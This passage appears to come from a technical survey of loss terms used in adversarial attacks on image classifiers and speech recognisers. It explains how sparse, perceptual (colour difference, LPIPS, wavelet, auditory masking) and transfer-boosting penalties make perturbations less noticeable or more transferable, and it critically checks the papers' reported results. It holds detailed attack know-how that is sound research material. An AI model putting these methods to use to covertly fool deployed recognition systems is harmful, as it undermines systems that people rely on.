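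The L1 examples also transferred better in one test, from an undefended MNIST network to one trained with defensive distillation, an early defence. With each attack at its best confidence setting κ, the L1 examples fooled the distilled network 99% of the time, compared with 88% for Carlini–Wagner.

### StrAttack

An L1 penalty does not favour changes that lie together. The structured attack, StrAttack, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, proposed, adds a group penalty and keeps a hard budget as well:

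$$\min_{\delta}\; f(x+\delta) + \gamma\|\delta\|_2^2 + \tau\sum_{G}\|\delta_G\|_2 \quad \text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\; x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

The groups G are square blocks that span all colour channels and measure 2 × 2 pixels on the small datasets and 13 × 13 on ImageNet. This f already includes the weight c.

No single proximal formula covers both penalties and both limits. StrAttack therefore keeps four copies of the perturbation, one each for the attack loss, the L2 penalty, the group penalty and the limits. Every copy then has an easy update:

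1. Scale the L2 copy down.
2. Shorten each block of the group copy by τ/ρ, where ρ sets how strongly the copies attract each other. If τ/ρ is 2, a block of length 8 shrinks to 6 and a block of length 1.5 disappears.
3. Clip the copy for the limits.
4. Move the attack copy along the gradient of f and towards the other three.
5. Update the multipliers that penalise disagreement between the copies.

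This is an augmented Lagrangian method like ALMA, except that its multipliers enforce equality between the copies, while γ and τ stay fixed. A further stage can fix the set of blocks that the attack has found and optimise the perturbation within them again, without the group penalty.

Xu and colleagues compared StrAttack with the Carlini–Wagner attack on randomly chosen target labels, and both always succeeded. Each cell gives the Carlini–Wagner average, then the StrAttack average.

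| Dataset | Values changed | L1 | L2 | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 493 / 119 | 21.3 / 18.1 | 1.90 / 2.16 | 0.53 / 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,956 / 487 | 12.1 / 7.1 | 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.036 / 0.050 |
| ImageNet | 263,140 / 52,328 | 198 / 152 | 0.68 / 1.06 | 0.030 / 0.075 |

StrAttack changes between a sixth and a quarter as many values as existing attacks do. According to the paper's abstract, the other norms stay at the same level. This is accurate for the L2 norm on CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet, where the L2 norm was 56% larger and the largest change to any value was 2.5 times as large.

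Xu and colleagues deleted the small changes from Carlini–Wagner examples, keeping as many changes as StrAttack makes, and only 6.7% of the examples still worked. The Carlini–Wagner attack relies on those small changes, so sparsity has to be part of the optimisation rather than imposed afterwards.

"Structured Adversarial Attack" also measures how much of each perturbation's length falls in the image regions most important to the classification. Over 500 ImageNet examples, the score was 0.77 for StrAttack and 0.65 for Carlini–Wagner. The group penalty contains no information about objects, so the selection of pixel blocks in those regions must come from the attack loss.

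The sum of block lengths is a stand-in for the number of changed blocks. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) penalises that number directly, again using proximal steps within an L∞ budget. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) replaces the penalty with a hard limit on the number of changed blocks, enforced by a mask that switches each block on or off.

### Between sparse and smooth

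Sparser perturbations tend to be less smooth. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026) looked for a compromise without adding a penalty. They capped the Lp norm, (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and varied p from 1 to 2.

One of their two sparsity measures, the Hoyer measure, rescales the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm so that 0 means equal changes everywhere and 1 means a single changed entry. In the 4 × 4 example, the bright corner and the scattered pixels both score 0.67. They measured smoothness by how much blurring or low-pass filtering changes a perturbation, and by how well straight-line extrapolation from neighbouring pixels predicts each value. For every p, they chose the cap that cut the model's accuracy to a third of its normal value, so that all the attacks were equally effective.

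Averaged over nine networks and four datasets, smoothness rose with p and levelled off near 1.4. Sparsity peaked around 1.3 and fell fastest between 1.4 and 1.8. The best compromise between smoothness and sparsity was usually at a p between 1.3 and 1.5, and it was lower for convolutional networks than for transformers. Eilers and colleagues attribute the surprising sparsity peak at 1.3, rather than at 1, mainly to the different algorithm they had to use at p = 1. The upper end of the range is therefore better supported than the lower. Although they did not test penalties, their results also give a reason to doubt that a pure L1 or L2 penalty is the best default.

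### ST: a penalty on the largest change

The stealthy transfer attack, ST, by Dai and colleagues is meant for perturbations that have to work on unseen models. Such attacks usually need large budgets, and at 16/255 they leave coloured speckles where many pixels sit at the limit. ST adds an L∞ penalty inside the L∞ budget:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; A(\delta) - \lambda\|\delta\|_\infty$$

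Combining the penalty, the budget and the valid pixel range in one proximal step has no simple formula, so Dai and colleagues rewrite the penalty as a maximum over a second variable z, the dual variable:

$$\lambda\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_{\|z\|_1\le\lambda}\; \sum_i z_i\,\delta_i$$

The entries of z share a total allowance of λ. To make the sum as large as possible, all of it must go to the largest change. For δ = (5, 3, 1) and λ = 2, the best z is (2, 0, 0), and the sum is 10, which is λ times 5. The budget now restricts only δ and the penalty's weight restricts only z, so each variable needs just one projection:

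$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta_t + \alpha(u_t - z_t)\big), \qquad z_{t+1} = \Pi_1\big(z_t + \beta(2\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t)\big)$$

The direction uₜ comes from the base attack, for example MI-FGSM's accumulated gradients. Π returns δ to the budget and the valid pixel range. In the second update, z accumulates the perturbation, extrapolated one step ahead so that it does not lag behind. Π₁ then reduces the size of every entry by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the sizes sum to at most λ. If z would be (5, 3, 1) and λ is 6, it becomes (4, 2, 0). The next step pushes the first pixel back by 4α and the second by 2α, and does not push back the third. Pixels with persistently large changes are therefore pushed back the most.

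ST is a borderline case. Its formula includes an ordinary auxiliary term with its own weight, but the attack changes the update step instead of following the gradient of the sum. The convergence proof covers only a convex loss with exact gradients and requires αβ < 1, but the default settings give αβ = 1.004.

Dai and colleagues tested ST on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with a budget of 16/255, ten steps and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Adding ST to MI-FGSM raised the average success rate from 42.86% to 44.19% and lowered the perceptual distance LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198. Across seven base attacks, ST lowered LPIPS by 17% on average. The success rate rose for six of them and dropped slightly for the seventh.

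The success rate is an average over the surrogate and seven unseen models. If both attacks fooled the surrogate every time, their average rates on the other seven would be 34.7% and 36.2%. Dai and colleagues also chose λ for each base attack using the same 1,000 images on which they report results, so the gains in image quality are probably somewhat overstated.

The penalty's share of the gain is harder to determine. The printed update adds αuₜ directly, whereas MI-FGSM takes the sign first. Yang and colleagues found with PGD that dropping the sign can by itself keep pixels away from the limit. A run of ST with λ = 0 would separate the two effects, but the reported range of weights starts just above zero. Image quality improved as the weight rose from small to moderate values, so the penalty very likely accounts for some of the gain.

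They also replaced the L∞ norm with the other two norms in the same scheme:

| Penalty added to MI-FGSM | Success rate | LPIPS | NIQE (lower means more natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 44.19% | 0.198 | 10.36 |
| L2 | 44.58% | 0.258 | 9.52 |
| L1 | 42.44% | 0.241 | 7.68 |

According to the paper's text, L∞ has the highest success rate, but in its table L2 does. L∞ is best on all nine image-quality measures except NIQE, which rates an image without reference to the original. The table has only one setting per norm, so it can't show whether a different weight would have brought L2 closer to L∞ in image quality.

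The L∞ penalty hardly ever lowers the L∞ norm, because at least one pixel usually ends up at the limit with or without ST. Dai and colleagues suggest that the penalty reduces the number of pixels at the limit. Their mean squared errors fit that explanation, since they correspond to a typical change of about 11.5 brightness levels for MI-FGSM and 8.6 with ST.

### Equal budget or equal success

Attack papers normally compare methods at the same perturbation budget. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 23 transfer attacks this way in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* and found that almost all produced more visible changes than plain PGD on five measures. They concluded that there may be a trade-off between transferability and stealth, and that a single L∞ limit is not enough for a fair comparison.

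Attacks with the same L∞ limit can differ widely in the L2 size of their perturbations. With a cap of 16 levels, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, measured a root-mean-square change of about 7 levels for PGD and 12 for its momentum version. They then added the L2 norm to the loss as a reward instead of the usual penalty, and ran each attack until it reached the same cross-entropy. Transfer improved for all seven attacks they tried. When they stopped every attack at a root-mean-square change of 15 levels, nearly all transferred equally well. Some of the apparent progress in transfer attacks may therefore come from making larger changes within the same cap. They recommend reporting both norms.

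Dai and colleagues instead attribute the conflict between transfer and stealth to holding the budget fixed. At 16/255, PGD's images look cleaner than those from stronger attacks, but it succeeds only 32% of the time. A stronger attack can reach 32% with a smaller budget, and when they varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255, the stronger attacks had better image quality at that success rate. ST's results also suggest that perturbation size does not fully explain transfer, because ST shrank MI-FGSM's perturbations without reducing their success.

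At about 50% success, MI-FGSM needed a budget of 22/255, or 20/255 with ST. MDCSMEF, a stronger base attack, needed 6/255 with or without ST. The base attack therefore affected the budget far more than the penalty did.

None of this invalidates the benchmark's measurements, and the results at 16/255 agree with them, with an LPIPS of 0.155 for PGD and 0.289 for MI-FGSM. Comparing attacks at equal success is useful for finding which one is least noticeable for a given effect. Robustness tests usually measure how often a model fails within a stated limit, which requires a fixed budget.

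"Least noticeable" here refers to scores from image-quality formulas. Zhao and colleagues included a study with human viewers, but Dai and colleagues did not, and they acknowledge that their nine measures are only proxies for what people see. They also did not test printed or photographed images, so it is unknown whether ST's advantage would hold for those.

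## Penalties based on human sight and hearing

The L1, L2 and L∞ norms treat every pixel and colour channel alike, but human vision does not. In *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) show this with a small square of solid green, with red, green and blue values of (15, 240, 15). They add the same random noise, of up to 15 levels, to either the green or the blue channel. The two changes have identical norms, but the noise is easy to see in the green channel and invisible in the blue. They use this example to argue that a change does not have to be small to be invisible.

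How noticeable a perturbation is also depends on its surroundings. A faint speckle is much easier to see against a clear sky than in gravel. A perceptual term therefore depends on both the original input x and the perturbation δ, and estimates how different x and x + δ seem to a person.

### Colour difference

CIEDE2000, the international standard for colour difference, describes each colour by lightness L, chroma C (roughly, how vivid the colour is) and hue H, and combines the three differences:

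$$\Delta E = \sqrt{\Big(\tfrac{\Delta L}{S_L}\Big)^2 + \Big(\tfrac{\Delta C}{S_C}\Big)^2 + \Big(\tfrac{\Delta H}{S_H}\Big)^2 + R_T\,\tfrac{\Delta C}{S_C}\,\tfrac{\Delta H}{S_H}}$$

The factors S and R_T come from large studies with human observers. S_C grows with chroma, for example, so the same change in chroma counts for less in a vivid colour than in a dull one. As a rough guide, Rony and colleagues describe a colour difference below 1 as imperceptible, one between 1 and 2 as visible on close inspection, and one between 2 and 10 as visible at a glance.

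Zhao and colleagues compute the perceived colour difference, ΔE, for every pixel and use the L2 norm of the results as the penalty. Its gradient is large for changes that alter the perceived colour and small for others, so the perturbation shifts toward less visible changes, such as those in the blue channel of a green area. They use this penalty in two attacks, PerC-C&W and PerC-AL. PerC-C&W substitutes it for the squared length in the Carlini–Wagner objective and keeps the binary search for the weight. PerC-AL has no weight and instead alternates between two kinds of step. It takes a step on the classification loss while the model classifies the image correctly, and a step that lowers the colour difference once the model misclassifies it. The image can cross the decision boundary repeatedly, and the attack returns the successful version with the lowest colour difference.

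The tests of both attacks used 1,000 ImageNet-style images with chosen target labels, and every attack in the table succeeded on all of them. The last column shows the total colour difference divided by the square root of the number of pixels, which gives a typical difference per pixel.

| Attack | L2 norm | Largest change (levels) | Total colour difference | Per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 2.51 | 1.59 | 318.0 | 1.06 |
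| Carlini–Wagner | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114.4 | 0.38 |
| DDN | 0.82 | 7.62 | 111.7 | 0.37 |
| PerC-C&W | 1.22 | 15.57 | 67.8 | 0.23 |
| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.04 | 57.1 | 0.19 |

PerC-AL makes larger changes than Carlini–Wagner but halves the colour difference. Carlini–Wagner's difference of 0.38 is already well below 1, however, so people probably couldn't see the improvement unless the changes were concentrated in a few places. Zhao and colleagues expect the penalty to matter most when the attack has to produce a confident error. In untargeted attacks where a wrong class's logit must exceed the true class's by 40, the typical colour difference per pixel is 0.81 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.39 for PerC-AL. The researchers also concede that neither kind of perturbation is well hidden in smooth areas with little colour.

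### Distance between network features

LPIPS starts from a network's activations for each image. At every position in every layer, it scales the vector of channel activations to length 1. It then divides each layer's activations by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate, and joins everything into one long vector φ(x). The distance is

$$d(x, x+\delta) = \|\varphi(x) - \varphi(x+\delta)\|_2$$

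This is the version without learned layer weights that Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use. Their Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) maximises

$$\max_{j\neq y} z_j - z_y \;-\; \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x,x+\delta) - \varepsilon\big)$$

where z_j is the logit of class j and ε is now a limit on LPIPS. Inside the limit the penalty is flat, so the attack follows the logit margin alone. Outside it, the gradient of d passes back through the feature network and pushes hardest on the pixels that change its features most. A change that the feature network barely registers costs almost nothing.

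A step of fixed size in pixels can be tiny or huge in LPIPS, so LPA first makes a trial move along its normalised gradient and measures how much LPIPS changes. If a move of 0.1 changes LPIPS by 0.02, the rate is 0.2, and a step of 0.5 in LPIPS requires a move of 2.5. The penalty's weight starts at 0.01, and after each of five rounds LPA multiplies it by ten if the image is outside the limit. If the final image is still outside, LPA projects it back within the limit.

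Their other attack, PPGD, enforces the same limit with a constraint rather than a penalty. At each step, it estimates the direction that raises the attack loss most for a given change in LPIPS, moves in that direction, and projects the result back within the limit. It estimates the direction by approximately solving a system of equations.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes to resist attacks of this kind. It classified 72.6% of clean images correctly. At an LPIPS limit of 0.5, measured with AlexNet, its accuracy fell to 29.2% under PPGD and 2.4% under LPA.

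### Low-frequency change

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, start from the observation that people notice changes to smooth areas and basic shapes more than changes to fine detail. Their attack, SSAH, uses a wavelet transform to split an image into one coarse component and three components of fine detail. Rebuilding the image from the coarse component alone gives φ(x), a blurred copy (not the LPIPS features above), and the penalty is

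$$R(\delta) = \|\varphi(x) - \varphi(x+\delta)\|_1$$

With the Haar wavelet that they use, φ replaces each 2 × 2 block of pixels with its average. If δ raises all four pixels of a block by 4 levels, the average rises by 4 and the block adds 16 to the penalty. If δ raises two diagonally opposite pixels by 4 and lowers the other two by 4, the average does not change and the block adds nothing. All the usual norms of δ are the same in both cases. The penalty's gradient is the same at all four pixels, so it shifts them together until the block's average returns to its original value, without changing the differences between them.

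SSAH also changes the attack loss to make the model's features for the altered image less similar to those of the original and more similar to those of the least similar image in the same batch. The penalty has a weight of 0.1. Results on CIFAR-10 include a version without the penalty, called SSA, to show the separate effects of the attack loss and the penalty. FID compares the statistics of network features between two sets of images, and lower is better.

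| Attack | Success | L2 norm | FID | Low-frequency change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.39 | 8.23 | 0.11 |
| SSA (no penalty) | 99.96% | 0.29 | 5.73 | 0.07 |
| SSAH | 99.94% | 0.26 | 5.03 | 0.03 |

The new attack loss and different optimiser settings account for 2.50 points of the 3.20-point improvement in FID over Carlini–Wagner, without the penalty. The penalty's effect is clearest in the last column, but that column measures almost the same quantity that the penalty is meant to reduce.

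### Distance weighted by local sensitivity

An adversarial patch changes one region of an image and leaves the rest untouched. Patches are usually garish. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, try to make one that nobody notices, with a penalty that charges more for changes in smooth areas:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{Sens}_i\,|\delta_i|, \qquad \mathrm{Sens}_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i + \nu}$$

Here n is the number of pixels in the patch, σᵢ measures how much the original image varies around pixel i, and ν is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If σ is 0.25 in foliage and 0.01 in sky, the penalty for a given change is about 25 times as large in the sky. The attack measures variation horizontally and vertically and uses the smaller value, so a straight vertical edge still counts as sensitive even though brightness changes sharply across it. The gradient of D pulls each pixel towards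 its original value with constant strength, proportional to Sensᵢ.

The full loss has three weighted parts: cross-entropy for the target label, minus cross-entropy for the correct label, plus D. The update rule uses the sensitivity a second time. For a colour value v of a pixel, it is

$$v \leftarrow v\,\Big(1 - \frac{\eta\,\bar g}{\mathrm{Sens}_i}\Big)$$

where ḡ is the gradient of the whole loss averaged over the three colour channels. All three channels of a pixel shrink or grow by the same factor, so (200, 100, 50) might become (180, 90, 45), a darker shade of the same colour. (The paper describes the three changes as equal in amount, but by its formula they are equal in proportion.) A value of exactly zero can never change under this rule.

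IAP also chooses where to place the patch, favouring highly textured regions that are important to the model's prediction. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 14% of the image and "toaster" as the target, it succeeded on 99.5% of images against a ResNet-50. PGD restricted to a patch, with a budget of 16/255, succeeded on 97.8%. Within the patch, LPIPS was 0.12 for IAP and 0.24 for PGD. Dutta and Zhang report that a larger weight on D makes the patch harder to see but slightly lowers the success rate, and that an excessive weight destabilises the optimisation, making the patch both easier to see and less successful.

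### Sound below the masking threshold

Hearing offers an unusually clear version of the same idea. A loud sound hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, an effect called auditory masking. From a recording one can compute, for each short stretch of time and each frequency band k, the level θₓ(k) below which an added sound should be inaudible. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, penalise only the part of the perturbation above that level:

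$$R(\delta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\; 0\big)$$

where p_δ(k) is the perturbation's level in band k. Suppose a recording masks added sound up to 40, 25 and 10 decibels in three bands, and the perturbation has levels of 35, 30 and 5. Only the middle band exceeds its threshold, by 5 decibels, so the penalty is 5/3 and its gradient acts on that band alone. A penalty on loudness would push hardest on the first band, which nobody can hear. As the middle band gets quieter, the attack can make up for the loss in the other two, which still have 5 decibels to spare.

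The attack has two stages. The first ignores masking and looks for a perturbation that makes the recogniser transcribe a chosen sentence, with a cap on the perturbation's amplitude that tightens as the attack succeeds. The second starts from that perturbation, removes the cap and minimises the recogniser's loss plus the weighted masking penalty. The weight rises while the recogniser still transcribes the chosen sentence and falls when it does not. The attack therefore adds the masking penalty only once the recogniser's loss is already low.

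Qin and colleagues kept a 100% success rate with full sentences as targets, and their study with human listeners supported the claim that the changes are effectively inaudible. Their design also has an advantage over most visual penalties because its threshold, which comes from research on hearing, sets the point where the penalty should stop. The colour penalty has no such threshold, so it continues to penalise changes that are already invisible.

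### Testing claims of imperceptibility

Most papers support the word "imperceptible" with scores from formulas. Such a score is weak evidence when the attack has minimised the same formula. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, I-FGSM has the smallest maximum change, DDN the smallest L2 norm and PerC-AL the smallest colour difference, so each attack scores best on the measure it was built to minimise. These results show that the optimisation works, but not which images look best. Zhao and colleagues report no study with viewers, only example images.

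A metric that the attack did not optimise is a better measure of how visible its changes are, but the metrics are not independent of one another. FID and LPIPS both compare network features, and SSAH's attack loss also acts on network features. A metric will probably become less reliable once an attack optimises it, because any metric reports a small distance for some changes that people can see. Random noise rarely produces these changes, but following the metric's gradient steers an attack towards them.

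The study by Laidlaw and colleagues is the best available check because it tested LPIPS itself. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an original image and an altered one, in either order, for one second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between. They then said whether the two were the same. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs from seven kinds of attack, each with three limits. When the two images were identical, 4.1% of answers were still "different". The table shows some of the results, with each attack's success rate on a model trained to resist that attack.

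| Attack | Limit | Judged "different" | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 4 levels | 11% | 44.3% |
| L∞ | 8 levels | 39% | 55.7% |
| L2 | 1,200 levels | 12% | 59.0% |
| PPGD | LPIPS 0.5 | 9% | 68.6% |
| LPA | LPIPS 0.25 | 14% | 76.5% |
| LPA | LPIPS 0.5 | 27% | 98.4% |

Across attacks and limits, the average LPIPS distance correlated with the share of "different" answers at r = 0.94, higher than for the L2 norm or SSIM, an older formula that compares brightness, contrast and structure. LPIPS is therefore a good guide to which settings are more visible on average, but a correlation between averages doesn't show how well it predicts visibility for a single image. At similar visibility, the perceptual attacks were stronger than the L2 and L∞ attacks.

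The two perceptual attacks also show the weaknesses of LPIPS as a metric. At the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, people saw a difference in 27% of LPA's pairs and 9% of PPGD's. The limit is only an upper bound, so PPGD may have stayed further below it, but LPA may also have been better at finding changes that AlexNet underestimates. Either way, Laidlaw and colleagues overstate the result when they call LPA imperceptible at this limit, because 27% is more than six times the rate for identical images. The rate is even higher, at 39%, for the familiar budget of 8/255.

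Dutta and Zhang also tested IAP on people. They showed 28 participants, all with a background in machine learning, 20 pairs of images, each pair made up of a clean image and an altered one. Participants could pick the left or the right image as altered, or answer that both were clean or both altered. Participants identified the altered image in 4.2% of the pairs from IAP and 94.5% of the pairs from the patch-restricted PGD.

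The gap is very large, and the viewers knew what to look for. But the 4.2% is not comparable with the Mechanical Turk figures, because the question was different. Participants who saw nothing could answer "both clean". If they had been forced to pick a side, guessing would have given 50%, and a result of, say, 60% would have revealed a faint visible trace that the four-way question can miss. The study also tested the whole attack, so it doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effects of the placement and the update rule.

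### Alternatives without a perceptual penalty on the pixels

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *AdvAD*, drop the perceptual penalty and try to make the perturbation as small as possible by the way they compute it. They derive the attack from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, but AdvAD uses no generative network. Written out, its result is

$$\delta = \sum_{t} w_t\,\mathrm{clip}\big(b_t\,\nabla \log(1-p)\big)$$

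where p is the model's probability for the correct class, and w_t and b_t are fixed sequences that shrink as the attack proceeds. The attack computes each gradient at its current estimate of the final image. The clipping guarantees that the sum respects a per-pixel budget.

Much of the effect comes from using log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. Its derivative with respect to the correct class's logit is −p, so the gradient shrinks as the attack succeeds. With cross-entropy, the gradient's magnitude is 1 − p, which grows from 0.02 to 0.99 as p falls from 0.98 to 0.01. PGD also discards the gradient's magnitude, so it keeps using up its perturbation budget after the model misclassifies the image. AdvAD nearly stops changing the image at that point, and with a budget of 8 levels and 1,000 steps, its largest change on ResNet-50 averaged about 2.6 levels.

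Li and colleagues compared it with PerC-AL and SSAH at their default settings on 1,000 images and four undefended models:

| Model | PerC-AL success | SSAH success | AdvAD success | SSAH L2 norm | AdvAD L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 2.65 | 1.06 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 10.3% | 84.6% | 100.0% | 2.24 | 1.49 |
| Swin-Base | 95.6% | 96.3% | 100.0% | 2.41 | 1.19 |
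| VisionMamba-Small | 6.5% | 49.8% | 99.7% | 1.95 | 1.62 |

On ResNet-50, AdvAD's LPIPS was 0.0005, compared with 0.0021 for SSAH and 0.0029 for PerC-AL. So when a model is easy to fool, a very small perturbation can score better on LPIPS than a larger one placed using a perceptual penalty. The comparison is harder to interpret for the other models because SSAH succeeded less often on them. SSAH's FID was better than AdvAD's on ConvNeXt and VisionMamba.

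Using fewer steps helped the examples fool another network but made the changes more perceptible. With 1,000 steps, examples made on ResNet-50 fooled MobileNetV2 18.3% of the time. With 10 steps they did so 44.3% of the time, but LPIPS rose to 0.0547, slightly worse than PGD's. An extreme version, AdvAD-X, skips every step at which the model already misclassifies the image. Its changes are often smaller than half a brightness level, so rounding to an ordinary 8-bit image would erase them. Li and colleagues instead feed the unrounded numbers straight into the model, which makes AdvAD-X a test of how fragile a network is rather than an attack that works through ordinary image files.

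Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, keep a perceptual penalty but apply it to the choice of attack. At each stage, DASH runs ten existing attacks, among them PGD, MI-FGSM and Carlini–Wagner, and takes a weighted average of the images they produce. The average is the input to the next stage. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$1.3\,p_y(x+\delta) + \big(1 - \mathrm{SSIM}(x, x+\delta)\big)$$

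over a set of images, where p_y is the model's probability for the correct class. The gradient of the SSIM term never moves a pixel directly. It shifts weight from attacks that damage the image to those that damage it less, and with three stages there are only 33 weights to learn, counting an option at each stage to do nothing.

Nafi and colleagues tested DASH on models trained to resist attacks. On one CIFAR-100 model, a single stage fooled the model on 72.9% of images with an SSIM of 98.5 out of 100, and two stages fooled it on all of them with an SSIM of 94.6. Three stages, the setting for the main results, gave 100% and 94.4. A carefully tuned Carlini–Wagner attack matched the three-stage success rate and SSIM, with a better FID (32.5 against 41.1). DASH did better when they compressed or cleaned the images before classification. Averaged over the plain model and four such defences, DASH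 succeeded 99.8% of the time and Carlini–Wagner 84.1%. They explain that the Carlini–Wagner hinge has no further effect once an image reaches the decision boundary, where a little compression can undo the error, while their own loss keeps lowering the correct class's probability.

AdvAD did much worse in Nafi and colleagues' tests than in its own paper. On an adversarially trained ImageNet model, it reached 89.2% success with an SSIM of 71.3 and an LPIPS of 0.195, hundreds of times its LPIPS on the undefended ResNet-50. This is partly because robust models require larger changes. But Nafi and colleagues probably also gave AdvAD a larger budget than its designers did, since they tried several configurations of each competing attack, and PGD scored an SSIM of 88 in the AdvAD paper even when using its full budget of 8/255.

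## Terms that help a perturbation transfer to unseen models

Perturbations often lose most of their effect when applied to a different model, as AdvAD's least visible ones did. ST makes transferable perturbations less visible, whereas the terms in this section are meant to improve transfer. They cannot use the unseen model's gradient, so each one rewards or penalises a quantity on the surrogate model that its designers expect to correlate with transfer.

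### Why perturbations overfit

Networks trained on the same photographs learn many of the same patterns, but each also responds to details that the others don't. For example, suppose two linear models take three inputs, and a higher score means an error. The surrogate has weights (0.4, −0.2, −0.15) and the unseen model has weights (0.3, 0.2, 0.05). A sign step on the surrogate raises the first input by ε and lowers the other two by ε, which raises the surrogate's score by 0.75ε but the unseen model's by only 0.05ε. Raising all three inputs by ε would add 0.05ε on the surrogate and 0.55ε on the unseen model. The surrogate's gradient alone does not show that the two models' weights have the same sign for the first input and opposite signs for the others.

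The effect is severe in real networks. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM perturbations made on ResNet-50 fooled that network on 99.6% of images, but fooled Inception-v3 on only 17.7%. The rate was 7.5% for ViT, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures to the fine, texture-like noise that pixel gradients produce. This noise exploits features specific to one architecture and is easily damaged by resizing or cropping the image.

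Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, compare the attack to training a network. The perturbation corresponds to the network's weights, and transfer to an unseen model corresponds to good performance on new data. An attack with one surrogate therefore resembles training on a single example, and methods that reduce overfitting in training may also help attacks transfer.

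### Features and attention

One way to reduce the dependence on the surrogate's final decision is to disturb its intermediate results too. Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (TAP), an attack from 2018, adds two rewards to the classification loss. In simplified form, it maximises

$$A(\delta) + \lambda \sum_{l} \|f_l(x+\delta) - f_l(x)\|_2^2 + \eta\,\|K * \delta\|_1$$

Here f_l(x) is the list of activations in layer l, and K ∗ δ is the perturbation blurred with a fixed kernel K. The first reward favours large changes in the features of every layer. A perturbation can cause an error on the surrogate by changing its features only slightly, in a direction its last layers happen to be sensitive to. Another network's last layers may not share that sensitivity, but they are more likely to fail if the features change a lot.

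The second reward favours smooth perturbations. If K averages each pixel with its two neighbours, a row of changes (4, 4, 4, 4, …) stays at 4 after blurring, while (4, −4, 4, −4, …) shrinks to ±4/3. The reward is therefore three times as large for the smooth row, although both rows have the same norms. A total variation penalty also favours smoothness, but it is lowest when the perturbation is zero. TAP's term also rewards larger perturbations, which may partly explain why it works, since Chen and colleagues improved transfer just by rewarding a larger L2 norm.

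The attention-guided transfer attack (ATA), from 2020, uses a map of the image regions that matter most to the classification. The map comes from Grad-CAM, a method for explaining a network's decisions. It multiplies each channel F_k of a convolutional layer by a weight a_k and adds up the results:

$$M(x) = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k a_k F_k(x)\Big)$$

The weight a_k is the derivative of the class's logit with respect to that channel, averaged over all positions. If two channels have values 2 and 1 at some position, and their weights are 0.5 and −0.3, the map has the value 0.7 there. ATA rewards the difference between the maps of the original and the altered image:

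$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; A(\delta) + \lambda\,\|M(x+\delta)-M(x)\|_2^2$$

This formula is also simplified. The idea is that different networks rely on similar parts of an object, so drawing the surrogate's attention away from those parts may affect other networks too. Since the weights a_k are derivatives, the exact gradient of this term involves second derivatives.

Several well-known attacks replace the classification loss with an objective based on internal features, rather than adding a term to it. The intermediate level attack (ILA) starts from a finished adversarial example and enlarges the feature change in one chosen layer. The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) minimises Σ w_k F_k(x+δ), where w_k estimates how much each feature supports the correct answer, averaged over randomly masked copies of the image. With features (3, 1) and weights (0.5, −0.2), the sum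 is 1.3, and the attack lowers it by suppressing the first feature and strengthening the second. The later BFA attack computes these weights from images produced partway through an attack and treats supporting and opposing features differently. None of the three has a λ to set to zero, so comparing them with MI-FGSM compares different objectives and doesn't isolate the effect of an added term.

### Interactions between parts of a perturbation

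Some pixel changes help an attack only in combination. For example, if several altered pixels form an edge, removing a few may make the edge useless. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, suspected that a perturbation has overfitted the surrogate model if its parts depend heavily on one another, so their interaction-reduced attack penalises this dependence.

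Let v(S) be the surrogate's margin, the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, when the attack applies only the parts of the perturbation in the set S. For a perturbation with two parts, the interaction is

$$I_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

Suppose the margin is −5 on the clean image, −4 with the first part alone, −3 with the second part alone and +1 with both. Separately the parts raise the margin by 1 and 2, but together they raise it by 6, so their interaction is 6 − (1 + 2) = 3. The interaction would be zero if together they raised the margin by 3, and negative if they raised it by less.

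A second perturbation might have parts that raise the margin by 2 and 3 separately and by 5 together. The first perturbation has a greater effect on the surrogate, but with a penalty weight of 0.5 it scores 6 − 0.5 × 3 = 4.5, while the second scores 5. On an unseen model that responds only to the second part of each perturbation, the first would raise the margin by 2 instead of 6, and the second would raise it by 3 instead of 5.

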